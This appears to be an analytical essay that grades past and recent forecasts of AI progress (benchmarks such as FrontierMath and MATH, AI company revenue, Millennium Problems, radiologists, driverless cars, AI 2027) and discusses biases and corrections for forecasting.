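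Most of these respondents had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or posts on X, and most of those with AI experience had five years of it or less. Half expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2030. Yet they predicted progress on FrontierMath better than the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has surveyed more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, along with members of the public, since mid-2025. When Todd joined the panel in August 2025, he forecast a score of 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. The score was already 40% at the end of 2025, as the AI Digest respondents had expected, and it reached 94% by September 2026. Todd's forecast of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, for the end of 2026 was also well above average, but the score had reached 53%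 by the end of 2025.

The simplest form of the plateau error, expecting scores to stop rising, has become rare in these forecasts. But forecasters still tend to underestimate how soon a low score can become a high one.

### Revenue grew faster than anyone expected

The AI Digest survey also asked respondents to predict the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median answer was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. The survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI calculated that this error was too small to explain the miss. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold, while respondents typically expected it to double or triple. Tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion.

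A year later, forecasts of AI revenue were again too low. According to Todd, superforecasters on the expert panel expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI improves extremely fast, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

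This is a milder form of Pesenti's error, which was to overlook what customers might pay. Recent forecasters knew that the companies had customers but assumed that growth would soon slow to a more normal rate. The tournament's teams also argued in 2022 that current trends might not be sustainable, and Hadshar lists this among their reasons for expecting advanced AI to take longer.

Revenue forecasts can also be too optimistic. Todd predicted $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, and he now suspects that this was too high.

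### Right for the wrong reasons

A forecast can be right by luck, so it helps to know the reasoning behind it. In July 2022 Steinhardt spent an hour with his research group listing what might raise scores on MATH and MMLU, and published the list with his own forecasts in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. A year later he graded both the list and the forecasts.

His forecasts were good. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, so he had given a lower score a 41% chance. The MMLU result fell at his 66th percentile.

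His reasoning also held up fairly well. He had expected MMLU scores to rise because language models were getting better in general, without special training for the test, which is how GPT-4 set the record. He had named most of the actual sources of improvement on MATH, but he forgot that larger models usually also train on more data. He also hadn't considered that the next record-holder might be worse in some respect than Minerva, the previous one. It trained on only 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text in its final stage, compared with Minerva's 26 billion.

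Other forecasters were wrong about how models would reach a milestone, which is closer to the errors of the 2010s. Pessimists about OSWorld thought that using a computer would require much better vision, but a model can do many of the tasks by giving the computer text commands, without looking at the screen. Survey respondents also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high. Many argued that models would struggle to invent a new kind of threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they also doubted that a model could meaningfully help someone with only basic training. Such help was enough for a high rating under OpenAI's rule, and Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5.2 could probably give it.

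Most recent forecasts can't be checked this way because the forecasters gave no reasons. Of the 317 people who forecast revenue, 33 explained their answer, and 22 of those explanations were too vague to show whether the person had even understood the question.

### Hopes and worries in forecasts

People rarely say what they want to happen, so it is harder to tell when they are predicting what they think ought to happen. Forecasts of green technology in the 2022 tournament may be an example, since they were much too optimistic. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the outcome was 0.01 million. The experts, who were closest to the technology,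 were further from the outcome in both cases. They may have wanted the technology to succeed, or have taken official targets too seriously, but the tournament's results can't show which.

In the same way, Steinhardt's forecasters overestimated progress only on the CIFAR-10 test, which measures safety against attack more than ability.

Worry can distort a forecast as much as hope can. Three-quarters of the AI Digest respondents saw more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. Some of those who forecast more than 5% expected fears about jobs and AI safety to spread quickly. People naturally expect others to notice what alarms them, though Epoch AI suspects that many respondents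 just picked a small round number.

### Dates decades away

The tournament's superforecasters predicted that "advanced AI" would arrive in 2060, with a 90% range of 2035 to 2120, and the experts predicted 2046. To qualify, a single system would have to pass a two-hour Turing test against a hostile questioner, answer expert questions in many fields, solve programming interview problems, and learn Montezuma's Revenge, the Atari game Brundage had misjudged, from at most 100 hours of play.

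Neither date can be scored yet, but there are signs that the participants had not thought hard about the distant future. In the institute's survey, the superforecasters gave a 3% chance of a year with more than 15% world economic growth by 2100, but a 3.8% chance of AI that would cause such growth by 2070. The second probability should be no higher than the first, since it covers a narrower event and 30 fewer years.

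The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether accuracy on short-term questions was related to long-term forecasts. It compared participants' scores on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so accurate forecasters were about as worried as inaccurate ones. Similarly, in the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as accurately as people who expected it later.

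Short-range forecasts are becoming more accurate, but this doesn't settle whether recent forecasts of AI repeat the earlier errors. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, and that researchers still need to learn how far this accuracy extends to other kinds of questions.

One recent long-range forecast has already proved about 28 years too late. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey that asked when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Their median answer was about 2054, Todd reports. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

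Few forecasters expected AI to help solve a Millennium Problem so soon. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, and Gary Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy". Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) has stricter conditions, requiring that the AI work independently and that a peer-reviewed journal publish the proof. Its 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge guided the search, so that proof would not meet Metaculus' conditions.

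The expert panel's question was easier, because AI only had to give substantial help. Experts and superforecasters both gave this about a 20% chance by 2030. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains why he said 40%. He gave weight to a remark DeepMind's Demis Hassabis made in early 2025, that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland gave only 2% for 2027, because the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, waits at least two years after publication before awarding one. He will probably be right about 2027, even though AI solved two of the problems in 2026. Anyone who grades the panel only on official results will miss this surprise until late 2028 at the earliest.

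*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers' median forecast for when AI will match people at everything also moved, from 2061 in Grace's first survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. It leaves open whether the researchers had learned from events or were following an old habit of predicting that such AI is 15 to 25 years away. That habit can't explain the first date, which was 45 years away at the time.

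The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows that the expert panel was still giving late dates in the spring of 2026. The median year for AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all desk work, if it arrives this century, was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The survey also asked for the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI would be able to finish 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The experts said 3.4 hours and the superforecasters 3.5. The research group METR had already measured one model at 3.1 hours on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. According to the institute's own findings, though, underestimating progress in 2026 is not much evidence that the panel is wrong about 2050.

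### Radiologists, driverless cars and AI 2027

Many forecasts have been too early. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones.

Hinton was right that software would learn to read scans, and most of the AI devices that American regulators have authorised are for medical images. But he overestimated its effect on the profession. Radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, carry out procedures and discuss findings with other doctors, and somebody has to be responsible for the diagnosis. Hinton also gave advice based on his forecast, which made the mistake more serious. A radiologist takes about ten years to train, so a country that had followed his advice in 2016 would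 be short of radiologists today.

Driverless cars have a similar history. In September 2016 John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that they would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute estimated that they provided 0.27% of ride-hailing trips in the United States at the end of 2024. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo, the leading operator, was giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. But Waymo had paused driverless freeway trips nationwide after California barred its cars from freeways because several had driven into a construction closure.

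The expert panel may be repeating Zimmer's mistake on a smaller scale. It expected driverless cars to provide 7.3% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027. Mayland predicted 2.2%, which equals the 2024 share doubled every year. Waymo was giving roughly 150,000 rides a week in late 2024, so half a million rides a week is about 0.9% of trips if the market has not grown. That is close to Mayland's path, whereas the panel's figure would require an eightfold increase within about a year. Mayland thinks the panel paid too little attention to regulators and to the work of expanding city by city.

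The AI 2027 scenario also predicted faster progress than occurred, except in revenue. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own work and found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as they had described. In July 2026, with more data, they raised this to 75%, meaning that progress they expected to take nine months took twelve. The benchmark result that surprised them most was on SWE-bench Verified, where they had expected 85% by the middle of 2025 and the best score was 74.5%. They also suspect that the largest training runs stopped growing for a while after February 2025, but they are very unsure because companies reveal so little about this.

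This is a good result for a story that many readers thought absurdly fast. It was also never their median forecast. In February 2026 Kokotajlo expected AI to fully automate coding in 2029, and Lifland expected this in the early 2030s. By the summer they had moved their dates slightly earlier, according to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026).

### One surprise behind many misses

Most of the forecasts that were too slow concerned language models. Language models set the records on MATH, MMLU and FrontierMath, reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad and brought in most of the revenue. Someone who underestimated them in 2022 was bound to get all of these wrong, and it would be a mistake to count them as separate failures. If N forecasts all have the same correlation r with one another, a standard formula gives the number of independent forecasts that would carry the same information:

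effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × r)

Ten forecasting misses that have a correlation of 0.5 with each other provide about as much evidence as 1.8 independent misses. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but it is probably high for forecasts about language models.

The older predictions have the same problem. The five candidate errors may largely reflect one unexpected success, the continued improvement of text prediction after GPT-2. Marcus on deep learning hitting a wall, Pesenti on budgets, Memisevic on video and Domingos on the end of the deep learning era seem to have made four different errors. If text prediction had stopped improving after GPT-2, however, Marcus would look far-sighted, nobody would have spent $100 million on a training run, and the new technique Domingos expected might have arrived.

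Forecasts on other subjects don't support a general rule that technology moves faster than people expect. In the tournament where forecasters underestimated language models, they overestimated hydrogen and carbon capture. Forecasters were also too optimistic about defending image classifiers and, earlier, about robots and driverless cars.

### Hindsight and loud predictions

People who sort old predictions into types of error already know what happened. The category "right direction, wrong route" is especially easy to apply in hindsight, because almost any partly correct prediction fits it.

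The verdict on a forecast can also depend on when it is graded. Epoch AI's reviewer had predicted in May 2025 that FrontierMath scores would clearly pass 50% by the end of the year, and thought even 75% was not unreasonable. When the score came in at 40.7%, he concluded that his mistake was reading too much into o3. Nine months later the score was 94%, which makes his forecast look good but a few months early. Steinhardt's practice of publishing his reasons beforehand is the best protection against this problem, because he could not quietly change his argument later.

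The choice of forecasts can reverse the result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects what it calls the "loudest" public predictions. By September it had settled five, of which four had failed. The failures were Hinton's prediction about radiologists and claims about 2025 by Elon Musk, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI. That list suggests that forecasts about AI are wildly optimistic, while the tournament's results suggest the opposite. Todd's review helps to reconcile them because he finds that company leaders were only a little too optimistic over the past 18 months, and that things they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

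People remember bold claims with short deadlines, and these fail more often than a careful forecaster's median prediction. The tournament avoided this bias by fixing its questions in advance, but someone still had to choose them, and people tend to ask about benchmarks that are attracting attention. Researchers build many of those benchmarks from problems that current models can't solve, so scores have more room to rise than to fall. Todd and the AI Futures pair were also grading themselves, though all three reported unflattering misses.

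### Which corrections hold up

Forecasting money and computing power explicitly is a correction worth keeping, because it would help whether or not language models surprise people again. A forecaster could write down the revenue she expects, the share that will go to training, how much computing power that buys and what benchmark scores should result. If revenue then grows fivefold, or lenders become less willing to lend, she knows which number to change. Each step should be graded separately, because the AI Digest respondents were close on most benchmarks but still got revenue wrong by half.

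In either case, it also helps to publish the reasons for a forecast and score them separately from the outcome, because this shows which part of an argument failed. Judging by Steinhardt's example, this takes an hour. On OpenAI's rating for chemical and biological risks, respondents were right to doubt that models would invent new threats but wrong to doubt that models could help beginners.

Long-range forecasts of dates should have wider ranges on both sides. The researchers who said 2054 needed a range that extended earlier, and Zimmer, who said 2021, needed one that extended later. Ranges for one-year forecasts are already about right. In the AI Digest survey, people could give a range they thought 80% likely to contain the outcome, and averaged over seven questions, 77% of the ranges did. Only revenue was clearly worse, at 58%, so widening every one-year range would lose information for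 little benefit.

Moving every forecast date earlier would be an overcorrection. On FrontierMath, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was about 30% too low before o3 came out. Forecasts made just after its release were about 10% too high, because people expected more gains like o3's. For driverless cars or carbon capture, moving the dates earlier would have made forecasts worse from the start.

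Dismissing every sign of a plateau or a shortage of money would be equally wrong. Scores on SWE-bench Verified did stop short of the level forecasters expected, and Anthropic's long contracts for computing power are a financial risk, even though the limit Pesenti predicted has held up poorly.

The tournament's results also don't justify ignoring superforecasters on AI. In 2022 they predicted slower progress than the experts did, but they have since changed their minds faster. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the superforecasters on the expert panel raised their rating of AI's likely impact by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.20 for the experts. They now expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably in 2028, two years earlier than the experts expect.
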